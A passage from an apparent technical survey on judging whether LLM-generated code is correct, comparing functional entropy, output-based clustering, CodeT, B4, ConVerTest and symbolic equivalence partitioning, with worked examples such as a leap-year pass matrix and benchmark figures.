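| Clusters from a text-inference model | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Least certain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Sequence probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |

On Python, functional entropy beat every token-probability score for every model. On Java the margins were small, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the least-certain-token score did better, 0.65 against 0.63. A measure based on functional equivalence had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Token-probability scores take much less compute, though, because they need one program instead of eleven and no judge.

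The rule for grouping programs affected AUROC far more than the formula for measuring agreement. Bouchard and colleagues also tried two simpler measures: the number of clusters, and the share of the ten samples equivalent to the first program. On Python, both had an AUROC within about 0.01 of functional entropy's for every model. Using the language-model judge instead of the text-inference model to group programs raised AUROC by more than 0.30 for most models.

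Other experiments also found that token probabilities are a weak signal for code. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, drew twelve programs per LiveCodeBench problem from each of seven models. They correlated each measure of uncertainty with the average fraction of hidden tests passed, so a good measure should have a strongly negative correlation. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to −0.74 for entropy over behavioural clusters. For entropy over token sequences, they ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 and were positive for three models. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested three small models and found correlations of only −0.22 to −0.42 between average token entropy and passing the tests. Token entropy can be high even when a model's programs all behave the same way, because the model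 may spread its probability over many variable names and ways of arranging the code.

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the programs. In Python, 96% of the clusters with more than one member contained only programs whose outputs matched on every test. The judge more often erred by separating programs that behave alike, splitting 10% to 18% of the Python programs from others with the same outputs. For SQL the figures were 42% to 45%, but these are upper bounds because the check recorded only whether each query was right or wrong.

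Unnecessary splits make agreement look lower than it is. Bouchard and colleagues note that AUROC stayed high despite these splits, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When the share measured with this judge is 0.5, the actual share of programs that behave alike may be much higher.

Results also vary with the choice of judge. Using GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered AUROC by up to 0.07. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69 on LiveCodeBench for semantic entropy with clusters judged by a language model, although its set of models was mostly different. Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the programs when a reliable environment and good tests are available, and recommend a judge when running them is impractical, such as for queries to a private database.

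### Grouping programs by what they do

Wei and colleagues compared five rules for grouping programs on the same problems, based on a text-inference model, numerical representations of the code, a measure of textual and structural overlap, symbolic execution, and the programs' outputs on generated tests. Grouping by outputs gave the strongest correlation with correctness for all four models tested. Symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific values, can in principle cover every input, but it often ran out of time, and the procedure then counted the two programs as equivalent by default.

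A simple method based on outputs is functional clustering, which Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) present in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*. It has five steps:

1. Sample n programs for the task.
2. Ask a language model for m test inputs, but not for the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, and record the outputs in order.
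4. Put programs with identical lists of outputs in the same behavioural cluster.
5. If the largest cluster contains at least a fraction τ of the programs, return any program from it. Otherwise, abstain.

Asking the model only for test inputs avoids relying on expected outputs, which a model that cannot solve the task may also get wrong. That model can still write valid inputs, such as a list of numbers to sort.

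Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method on 219 LiveCodeBench problems, with 50 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. On average, 34% of the programs were correct. Always returning a program from the largest cluster solved 49% of the problems. They set aside seven problems that accept several outputs. On the remaining 212, the method answered 36.8% of the problems with a threshold that kept the error rate of returned programs to 2%. With a threshold of 0.57, it answered 15.6% and made no errors.

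The zero-error result is uncertain because it covers only about 33 returned programs. With no errors in 33 programs, the true error rate could still be as high as 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the threshold after seeing which programs were wrong, which makes the result look more favourable. Each model wrote half of the programs, so a cluster with a share above 0.5 must include programs from both, and the result depends on agreement across models as well as within one.

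The right threshold also varies between benchmarks. Ravuri's thesis on the same method, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), gives thresholds of 0.34 to 0.57 for LiveCodeBench but 0.70 to 0.84 for HumanEval, where all the programs came from GPT-4o. A share of 0.6 would exceed every LiveCodeBench threshold but none of the HumanEval ones.

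### What the exponential bound covers

Ravuri and Amarasinghe also prove a bound for the abstention rule. Let C be the true probability that a sampled program has a certain behaviour, and suppose C is below the threshold τ. The probability that this behaviour nevertheless reaches a share of τ among n samples is at most e^(−nD), where

D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

With τ = 0.57, C = 0.37 and n = 100, D is about 0.082 and the bound is about 0.0003. Doubling the number of samples squares the bound, making it less than one in ten million.

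This limits the risk of accepting a behaviour that seems common only by luck, but not the risk of accepting a wrong behaviour that really is common, because the formula does not include correctness. For example, Model C gives its wrong answer to the round-table question with probability 0.90, so that answer would pass a threshold of 0.57 almost every time.

### Differences that the test inputs miss

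If two programs differ on a fraction d of all inputs, and the m test inputs are independent random draws, the probability that none of them reveals the difference is

(1 − d)^m.

If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, the probability that they agree on every randomly chosen test input, and so would end up in the same cluster, is 0.37 with 100 inputs and 0.007 with 500.

Larger differences are easier to detect. If two programs differ on 30% of inputs, testing ten inputs will miss the difference only about 3% of the time. This may be why He and colleagues saw no measurable change in AUROC when they increased the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. Rare differences may have little effect on how a measure ranks problems, but they matter to anyone who uses the program, because a program that fails on even one valid input is incorrect.

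The formula assumes random inputs, and well-chosen ones can do better. A program that fails only on an empty list will pass nearly any number of random tests, but testing it on an empty list reveals the bug. Ren and colleagues therefore make half of their inputs edge cases, such as zero, −1, very large numbers and empty or one-element lists, and ask a language model for typical inputs for the other half. But if every input is small, even a thousand may not reveal a mistake that affects only large ones.

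Some published results rely on information that a user would not have. By default, He and colleagues generated inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. When they generated inputs from only the function's interface and the task description, AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on their better-performing measure. On other benchmarks, it fell by about 0.01 to 0.09.

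### Crashes, timeouts and partial agreement

A program may crash or run out of time instead of returning a value, and researchers treat these outcomes differently. Ren and colleagues count two programs as agreeing on an input if both raise the same type of error. They never count two timeouts as agreement, because one program might be stuck in an endless loop while the other is only slow. They also treat a program with a syntax error as disagreeing with every other program.

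He and colleagues grade how much two programs' results differ on a given input. A crash and a normal output count as fully different, two crashes with different errors as 0.8 different, and two crashes with the same error as 0.6 different. Time limits also vary between studies, from 0.2 seconds per input for He and colleagues to five seconds for Ren and colleagues, so a slow program could time out in one study and finish in the other.

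Exact grouping also ignores how much two programs differ. Programs that disagree on one of ten test inputs go into separate clusters, just as they would if they disagreed on all ten. Adding test inputs can split clusters but never merge them, so for a fixed set of programs the majority share can only stay the same or fall. A threshold chosen with ten inputs may therefore be too strict with five hundred.

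He and colleagues address this by weighting each pair of clusters by the average difference between their outputs, d_ij. Their measure of overall disagreement is

Σ s_i s_j d_ij,

where the sum counts each pair of clusters once. If ten programs split six to four and the clusters differ on one input in ten, the result is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024. If they differ on every input, it is 0.24. The majority share is 0.6 in both cases. A variant measures only how far the other programs differ from the one the user would receive. Its AUROC on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 over four models.

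He and colleagues report much lower figures, 0.53 to 0.69, for the incoherence measure of Valentin and colleagues, which is the chance that two sampled programs differ on a random input. If no program crashes, the weighted sum is exactly half the incoherence, so both give the same ranking. The gap in the figures must therefore come from something else, such as how crashes are scored or how He and colleagues ran the comparison.

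Ren and colleagues build a matrix of the fraction of inputs on which each pair of programs agrees. They divide it by the number of programs and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. If every pair agrees on all inputs or on none, the nonzero eigenvalues are each cluster's share of the programs, and the result is the ordinary entropy H. Partial agreement between clusters lowers the entropy. They report AUROC above 0.85 on several benchmarks.

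### Tasks with several valid outputs

All of these comparison methods can understate agreement when a task has several correct outputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe treat such tasks as out of scope, and Wei and colleagues study only tasks with a single correct behaviour.

Converting outputs to a standard form sometimes solves the problem. For example, if a task accepts a list in any order, sorting each output before comparing it removes the irrelevant differences. But no such conversion helps with the earlier task of returning any prime factor of n.

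An alternative method compares programs by which conditions their outputs satisfy. He et al. used it for BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks include random operations and often allow a range of valid outputs. They derived test predicates, which are checkable statements about what a correct program does, from each task's specification and grouped programs by which predicates they satisfied. AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.67, compared with 0.84 on LiveCodeBench, though BigCodeBench is also more demanding in other ways.

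Grouping by predicates works only if the predicates are strict enough. For the prime-factor task with n = 15, the condition "the output is prime and divides n" puts a program that returns 3 and one that returns 5 in the same cluster. If the condition is only "the output is prime", a program that always returns 2 also falls in that cluster, even though 2 does not divide 15.

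## What do generated tests add?

Clustering programs by their outputs requires test inputs but no expected outputs. If the model also generates expected outputs, an observer can check whether its programs agree with its tests as well as with each other. A match is useful evidence as long as the programs and tests don't share a mistake.

### Two kinds of test predicate

Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, use two kinds of test predicate as inputs to Speculyzer, a learned estimator of whether a program is correct. An input-output test gives one input and its expected output. For the task of returning any prime factor of n, a model might write:

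```python
assert prime_factor(15) == 3
```

A logical relation is a condition that should hold between any input and its output:

```python
def check(n):
    f = prime_factor(n)
    assert n % f == 0
    assert is_prime(f)
```

The helper function `is_prime` checks whether a number is prime. For n = 15, the input-output test rejects a correct program that returns 5, while the relation accepts both 3 and 5.

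A relation can also be easier to write than an exact test. To write an exact test for n = 8051, the model has to work out that 8051 = 83 × 97, but it can write `check` without factoring anything. Li and colleagues note that language models are bad at predicting the output of an unfamiliar program, though they can often state reasonable constraints on that output. They expected input-output tests to work better on typical tasks and relations to help with unusual ones. With the larger of their two models, input-output tests alone predicted correctness better than relations alone on HumanEval, where some task descriptions include worked examples. The two kinds did about equally well on MBPP, and combining them gave the best results on both benchmarks.

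The advantage disappears if the relation has to describe the task completely. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for writing formal specifications, examined 187 problems for which gpt5.3-codex had written an incorrect specification and found that the model wrote a correct program for 153 of them. Specifications can also be too strict. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) describes generated specifications that check a program's internal variables and so reject other programs with the same correct behaviour.

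### Finite checks and empty tests

Running a program once shows whether it passes an input-output test. A relation is meant to hold for every input, and no procedure can decide this for all programs, so Li and colleagues ask the language model for a few inputs and check the relation on those. A failure on a valid input proves that the program violates the relation, but a pass shows only that the relation held on the chosen inputs. For example, a program that always returns 3 would pass `check` on 15, 21 and 33. Checking this way therefore overstates how many relations a program satisfies.

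Some predicates check nothing. In an example from Li and colleagues, a generated test for a function that differentiates polynomials has only a "TODO" comment in its body, so every program that runs without crashing passes it. Such vacuous predicates inflate agreement. If two programs have opposite results on each of five predicates, their agreement is zero, but adding five vacuous predicates raises it to half.

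It is better to check whether a deliberately broken program fails each predicate than to discard every predicate that all the sampled programs pass. When all the programs are correct, they pass every valid test, so this rule would discard the valid tests too. To explain a program to a user, Li and colleagues prefer to show a predicate that few of the other sampled programs pass.

### The pass matrix

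Checking every program against every predicate produces a pass matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each predicate. Suppose a model writes five programs that decide whether a year is a leap year, and five input-output tests. Programs A, B and C are correct. D and E treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, ignoring the rule that a century year must be divisible by 400. Two of the tests contain the same mistake.

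| Test | A, B, C | D, E |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | pass | pass |
| 2023 is not | pass | pass |
| 1900 is not | pass | fail |
| 2100 is (wrong) | fail | pass |
| 1800 is (wrong) | fail | pass |
| Tests passed | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The correct programs, A, B and C, form the larger cluster (three programs to two), but the incorrect ones, D and E, each pass more tests (four to three). CodeT, the selection method introduced earlier, multiplies cluster size by the number of tests passed. A, B and C score 3 × 3 = 9, while D and E score 2 × 4 = 8, so CodeT returns one of the correct programs.

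Vacuous predicates distort this score too. Each one adds three points to the larger cluster and two to the smaller, so with enough of them the score depends almost entirely on cluster size.

### CodeT

Chen and colleagues used the same model to write both the programs and the tests. To get tests, they gave the model the task description and function header, a placeholder for the function's body, a comment with an instruction to check the function, and the word "assert" to start the first test. They removed any worked examples from the task description. On HumanEval, they sampled 100 programs and 100 batches of tests per problem, and kept up to five tests from each batch.

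CodeT then runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests, together with those tests, form a consensus set. A set's score is its number of programs times its number of tests, and CodeT returns any program from the highest-scoring set.

These groups can be coarser than clusters based on outputs. If the expected output is 3, a program that returns 7 and one that returns 9 both fail the test, so they may end up in the same group. But, as with output clusters, a single different result separates two programs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) proves that measuring how similar programs are gives a less noisy estimate than requiring them to match on every test.

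Besides the assumption that incorrect programs rarely agree by chance, CodeT relies on the programs and tests being independent random samples from the model.

In 2022, CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% for code-davinci-002, then the strongest of OpenAI's Codex models. Grouping the samples by their outputs on the same test inputs and choosing the largest group reached 55.1%, so the expected outputs in the generated tests accounted for more than half of the gain. The improvement was much smaller on the harder, competition-level problems of APPS, a benchmark collected from coding websites, where pass@1 rose from 1.8% to 2.2%.

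CodeT's score can help or mislead. It helped on a HumanEval problem where the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The largest set contained 61 correct programs, which passed 218 tests, while a set of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary case passed 226. Counting only the tests passed would have selected the incorrect set. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests passed, which gave 13,298 for the correct set and 6,780 for the incorrect one, so it selected the correct set.

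The other problem asks for a list to be sorted in a direction that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs summed the whole list instead and passed 138 tests. Three correct programs passed 158. The incorrect programs scored 552 (4 × 138) and the correct ones 474 (3 × 158), so CodeT chose an incorrect program although the correct ones had passed more tests.

### Wrong tests and weak tests

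Better tests help even when the programs stay the same. When Chen and colleagues paired programs from CodeGen, a weaker model, with tests from code-davinci-002, pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

An incorrect test can affect the choice only if at least one sampled program passes it. Otherwise, it adds nothing to any set's score. Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but at least one sampled program passes it. The tests for 2100 and 1800 in the leap-year example are toxic.

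Newer models still write many incorrect tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, a large Qwen coding model and a small Gemma model on two sets of difficult Python tasks. When the models wrote each test in one step, 35% to 70% of the tests were valid, meaning the reference solution passed them.

The most common fault in a sample of 100 invalid tests was expecting behaviour that the description did not specify (28%). Others called a library function incorrectly (19%), had the function's logic wrong (15%), or had an edge case wrong (12%). These faults probably differ in how much they distort CodeT's results. A test with a broken library call is likely to fail for every program, while one based on a misreading of the task may pass for programs based on the same misreading.

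For the strongest models, weak tests are now a bigger problem than wrong ones. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. On average, 88% of the tests were valid. It then ran the suites on about 74 faulty versions of each application, each breaking a single requirement. 96.1% of the tests written by the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, were valid, but its suites detected only 55.5% of the faulty versions. Four of the six agents detected fewer than 40%.

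Access to a working copy of the application did not improve detection. The suites were often too small and left out the combinations of inputs that would have revealed a fault. One application had to accept several file paths, but an agent's test used only one and missed a version that ignored the second. Such tests pass both correct and incorrect programs, so they overstate agreement much as vacuous tests do.

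Egashira and colleagues had repeatedly revised their specifications to remove ambiguities, so the share of valid tests may be lower for an ordinary task description. Their tasks are also large applications, not difficult algorithmic puzzles. For those puzzles, *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that writing a test can be as hard as solving the problem. Models produced no usable tests for some problems that allow only inputs with a very constrained structure.

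Existing solutions to a problem do not always remove this difficulty. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) tried to build tests for 32,500 competition problems that came with supposedly correct programs, and succeeded for 81.9%. For 6.62% of the problems, all the supplied programs were wrong. For another 5.85%, a consensus check removed every generated output.

### One misreading, two matching mistakes

The main objection to using generated tests as evidence is that the same misreading of a problem can produce both a program and the test it passes. Sion and April (2026) make this argument in *Who Verifies the Builder?* and compare the problem to an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together.

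CodeT's independence assumption does not rule this out, because independent samples from one model can still share an error. Chen and colleagues examined 53 HumanEval problems on which a weaker Codex model had written a correct program that CodeT did not rank first. They attributed about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

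Shared misreadings can make generated tests worse than no tests. Suppose that, over many samples, 55% of leap-year programs are correct and 45% ignore the century rule, while the five tests stay the same. A majority vote would choose a correct program. CodeT would give the correct programs a score of 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 and the incorrect ones 0.45 × 4 = 1.80, so it would choose an incorrect program. Accurate tests can have the opposite effect, leading CodeT to choose a correct program even when most are incorrect. If the correct programs passed four tests and the others three, CodeT would choose correctly whenever more than about 43% of the programs were correct.

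Showing the model an incorrect program makes the problem worse. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests with buggy code in the prompt, only about 3% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Many of the others encoded the bug as correct behaviour. CodeT avoids this source of error because its prompt for writing tests does not include the sampled programs.

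Sion and April inserted 46 faults into three services to test whether separating the test writer from the builder helps. Tests from a model that started with a fresh context detected more faults than tests from the model that had built the software. Using a model from another provider did not increase detection further. But the original programs were correct, so the experiment mostly measured what the builder had failed to test. It gives little evidence about how often different models misread a task in the same way.

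### Filtering tests by consensus

Taherkhani and colleagues try to remove incorrect tests without using a reference solution. In their method, ConVerTest, the model first writes test stubs, which contain an input and a function call but no expected output. It then completes each stub several times, and the method keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model writes candidate programs, generates and answers questions about each one, and revises the program if the answers reveal a fault.

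ConVerTest runs the programs on the tests and groups programs that pass the same ones. It scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs. It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group as a temporary reference and discards every test that this program fails.

| Stage | Valid tests |
|---|---|
| Whole test written in one step | 35–70% |
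| Stub first, then one completion | 45–74% |
| Stub first, then a vote on completions | 51–77% |
| After filtering by consensus | 84–91% |

Across three models and two benchmarks, the filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and the tests' ability to detect faulty programs fell by at most two percentage points.

These gains show that the temporary reference is usually good enough to identify bad tests. But the filter cannot correct a misreading that wins the consensus. In the leap-year example, the incorrect group outscores the correct one, 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 to 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2, because the square root reduces the larger group's advantage. ConVerTest would take D or E as its reference, discard the test for 1900, and keep the wrong tests for 2100 and 1800, so the incorrect programs would pass every remaining test.

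### Expected outputs chosen by vote

Another approach gets expected outputs by running candidate programs instead of asking the model for them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *X-Coder* to make tests for a large set of synthetic programming tasks, which they used to train models. They generated inputs, ran several candidate programs on each, and took the most common output as the expected one.

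In a check on 500 competition problems with known answers, the vote among eight programs per problem from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct output for 94.7% of the test inputs. Doubling the number of programs to 16 raised this only to 95.1%, which suggests that many programs shared most of the remaining errors.

Mixing models helped a little. In a separate comparison, four programs from DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct output 89.9% of the time, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from a Qwen model did so 92.6% of the time. Adding two more from each model raised the figure to 92.9%. The gain from mixing is evidence that some errors were specific to one family of models.

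People checked 150 of the synthetic tasks and found the voted outputs correct for 87.3% of them. Nearly all the failures came from a formatting fault that left the expected output empty, which a simple filter can catch. Wu and colleagues still warn against treating their checks as a substitute for ground truth.

A program that gives the majority output on every input passes every voted test by construction, so its perfect score adds no evidence about the model's capability on that problem beyond the size of the majority. Using voted tests to judge the programs that produced them therefore counts the same vote twice, though the tests can be useful for judging other programs, such as those a model writes during training.

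### A Bayesian account of the pass matrix

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examines which programs are most likely to be correct when both the programs and the tests may be wrong. Its model assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. An incorrect program passes a correct test with probability θ₁ and an incorrect test with probability θ₀.

Each consensus set then gives a possible explanation of the pass matrix, in which its programs and the tests they pass are correct and all other programs and tests are wrong. B4 estimates how probable each explanation is and chooses the most probable one. Since θ₁, θ₀ and the overall shares of correct programs and tests are unknown, B4 averages over assumed distributions for all four. The resulting score is a product of four beta functions, which give the method its name.

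The leap-year matrix shows how much depends on θ₀. If A, B and C are correct, then D and E, the incorrect programs, passed four of their six runs on correct tests and all four of their runs on incorrect ones. If D and E are correct instead, then A, B and C passed six of twelve runs on correct tests and all three on the only incorrect test, the one for 1900. With θ₁ fixed at 1/2, the two explanations give the matrix probabilities of

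(1/2)⁶ θ₀⁴ and (1/2)¹² θ₀³.

The ratio of the first to the second is 64θ₀. If the two explanations are equally likely in advance, the correct one is more probable only when θ₀ is above 1/64 (about 0.016).

But θ₀ is high when incorrect programs and incorrect tests share misreadings, so the calculation needs an assumption about how often they do. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that θ₀ was close to zero for most HumanEval problems, and they chose a prior distribution concentrated near zero. With any of the three settings they report, B4 would choose D or E in the leap-year example. Their experiments used at least 50 programs per problem, so this small example is not a typical test of the method. They acknowledge that misreadings can raise θ₀, but argue that the benefits of assuming a low value outweigh this drawback.

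Their results for Codex show the benefits clearly on problems where some, but fewer than half, of its programs were correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with each rule for choosing a program.

| Rule | HumanEval | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| Largest consensus set | 27.6 | 2.5 |
| Most tests passed | 43.2 | 16.2 |
| CodeT | 54.6 | 16.0 |
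| B4, three settings | 52.9–56.9 | 21.9–24.0 |

On the APPS problems, choosing a program from the largest group did worse than choosing one at random, because incorrect programs often formed that group. Choosing the program that passed the most tests succeeded more than twice as often as choosing at random. The generated tests therefore provided information that agreement among the programs did not.

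Chen, Hong and colleagues also prove that CodeT and pass counting fail under different conditions. Pass counting needs many correct tests. With a fixed set of tests, it becomes less reliable as the number of incorrect programs grows, because one of them may pass many tests by luck. CodeT becomes more reliable as the number of programs grows if the success rate is high enough, but otherwise its chance of choosing an incorrect program approaches 1.

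A more exact calculation does not remove these limits. B4 simplifies by assuming that all the programs in a consensus set are correct or incorrect together. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculated the exact probability that each program is correct under B4's model, using 1,345 pass matrices of 16 programs each, mostly from competition problems. With B4's three standard settings, the exact calculation never changed which programs ranked highest.

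In 774 of the 1,345 matrices, none of the programs passed all the available hidden tests, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded. In one of these matrices, the largest group was 12 of the 16 programs, which all passed the same generated test and failed the other 14. Another program passed all 15 generated tests but still failed at least one hidden test.

Cai's matrices also cast doubt on the assumption that correct programs behave identically. In 156 of them, at least two programs passed all the available hidden tests but had different results on the generated ones. Some of these programs may have been incorrect, since there were at most eight hidden tests per problem. But the same pattern would appear if a problem had several valid outputs and the generated tests accepted only one.

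If the programs and tests share a misreading, correcting it requires information from another source. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) calls tests like CodeT's ungrounded, because the model invents each expected value. It proposes listing the rules in an external specification and writing one test for each. For the leap-year task, a written rule about century years would suggest 1900 as a test case and provide a way to determine the expected output.

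## How does judging solvability differ from choosing an output?

In more than half of Cai's pass matrices, no program passed all the available hidden tests. CodeT and B4 would still return a program in each case, because they only rank the sampled programs against one another. To judge whether the best program is good enough, a user needs a score that means the same thing on every problem.

### Two tasks

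A selector takes n outputs for one problem and returns the one with the highest score s(x, y), where x is the problem and y is the output. It never compares outputs for different problems, and it always returns an output.

A capability estimate is a number for the whole problem, such as the probability that the majority answer is correct. The user abstains if the estimate is below a fixed threshold, so a value of 0.7 must mean roughly the same thing on every problem.

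Selection depends only on the order of the scores within a problem, so adding a constant c(x) to every score for problem x does not change which output wins. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make this point in *Poolwise* about reward models, which are trained to score responses, and note that such a shift can change any decision that compares scores across prompts. Multiplying all the scores for a problem by a positive constant likewise preserves the winner but can change comparisons across prompts.

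CodeT scores a set of programs by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. This score can be a misleading measure of solvability if, for example, a model writes 50 programs for each of two problems but many more tests for one of them.

| | Unsolved problem | Solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 500 | 20 |
| Top-scoring set | 12 programs, 100 tests | 25 programs, 16 tests |
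| Consensus score | 1,200 | 400 |
| Highest possible score | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| Score as a share of the highest possible | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| Programs in the top set | wrong | correct |

A threshold of 800 would return the wrong program and withhold the correct one. Dividing each score by the highest possible score for that problem ranks the two problems correctly without changing which program is chosen for each. But a normalized score of 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance of success, and adding vacuous tests would raise it.

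Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much harm such a shift can do. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, scored all the responses with six reward models, and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the average human rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest fall removed about three quarters of that model's advantage over keeping responses at random. They were filtering training data, but an abstention threshold also compares scores across prompts.

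The same arithmetic can prevent a model from learning to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a reward that includes a penalty for answering. For each question, the training procedure samples several responses and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each one. If every response is an answer, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and the subtraction cancels it.

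### Four combinations

A score can be good or bad at each task separately.

| | Comparable across problems | Not comparable across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks outputs well within a problem | An accurate probability of correctness for each output | CodeT's raw score when test counts vary |
| Ranks outputs badly within a problem | The problem's success rate, assigned to every output | A random number |

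Reward models are often good at choosing among responses but poor at estimating whether the chosen one is good enough, because their training data usually records only which of two responses a person preferred, and the preferred response may still be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested the usual practice of returning the highest-scoring of N responses. They found that the number of returned responses below a minimum standard more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

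Rho and Lee's remedy is to let the people who label the data reject all the responses. The trained score is then the log-odds that a person would choose a response over rejecting everything. Subtracting the value of rejection does not change the ranking within a prompt, but it makes zero the limit of acceptability for every prompt. Rho and Lee generate responses in small batches and check the best score against a threshold. With settings chosen for reliability, this returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses.

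A confidence measure can also be good at estimating solvability but poor at selecting an answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A measure could assign 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the answers given 0.95 and 5% of those given 0.05 would be correct, but it could not help choose between two answers to the same question because both would have the same score. In the paper's experiments, the best calibrated of four confidence measures was the least useful for weighting votes.

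Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in practice. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over the whole dataset, but at 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

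Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt often tied. In a separate test on pairs of responses, having GPT-5 compare the two directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when it had given both the same score.

Judging solvability and choosing an output can both be done well only with a probability for each output that is accurate within and across problems. Li and colleagues designed Speculyzer to produce such probabilities. They call predicting whether a problem can be solved "a harder, more general problem" than ranking programs.

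### Why agreement can miss a rare correct answer

The majority share says something about one output, the majority answer. It says much less about whether any of the other samples is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. If 60% of its samples give the same wrong answer, the majority share will be about 0.6 and the majority answer will be wrong. If instead no wrong answer has a probability above 1%, the correct answer is the most likely one, but its share will be only about 0.05, and almost any threshold would lead to abstention.

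In both cases, 100 samples will include at least one correct answer with a probability of 0.994, so a user with a proof checker can nearly always solve the problem. This can't be inferred from agreement, because the samples would look much the same if the correct 5% were replaced by more errors. Anyone reporting an estimate based on agreement should therefore say that it measures the chance that the majority answer is correct, rather than the chance that at least one sample is.

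Generated tests can sometimes identify such a minority because the number of tests a program passes does not depend on how many other programs behave the same way.

### Measuring selection

The usual measure of a selector is its pass@1 after ranking n samples, which is the share of problems on which the top-ranked output is correct. Li and colleagues write it as pass@1,n. Choosing at random gives the average success rate, and the ceiling is the score of an oracle that always finds a correct output if there is one. That ceiling equals pass@n. Landesberg's recovery rate places a selector between the two:

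recovery = (selector − random) / (oracle − random).

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents symbolic equivalence partitioning (SEP), a method for selecting one of several sampled programs. SEP first discards any program that fails the worked examples in the problem statement. It then uses symbolic execution to search for a valid input on which two programs behave differently. If the search finds none within a time limit, SEP puts the two programs in the same cluster. It returns a program from the largest cluster.

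On one LiveCodeBench problem, all ten sampled programs passed the worked examples. The search found the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. After further comparisons, SEP had grouped the programs into four clusters. The largest held seven programs, all correct.

Cho and colleagues tested SEP with seven open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved with ten programs per problem.

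| Choice of program | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.754 | 0.565 |
| CodeT | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| SEP | 0.826 | 0.647 |
| Oracle | 0.873 | 0.704 |

SEP's recovery rate is about 60% on both benchmarks, and CodeT's is about 33%. SEP also doesn't need generated tests. But its lead depends on the worked examples, which provide a small amount of ground truth. Without the first filter, which uses those examples, SEP's averages fall by 4.4 and 4.0 percentage points, to slightly below CodeT's.

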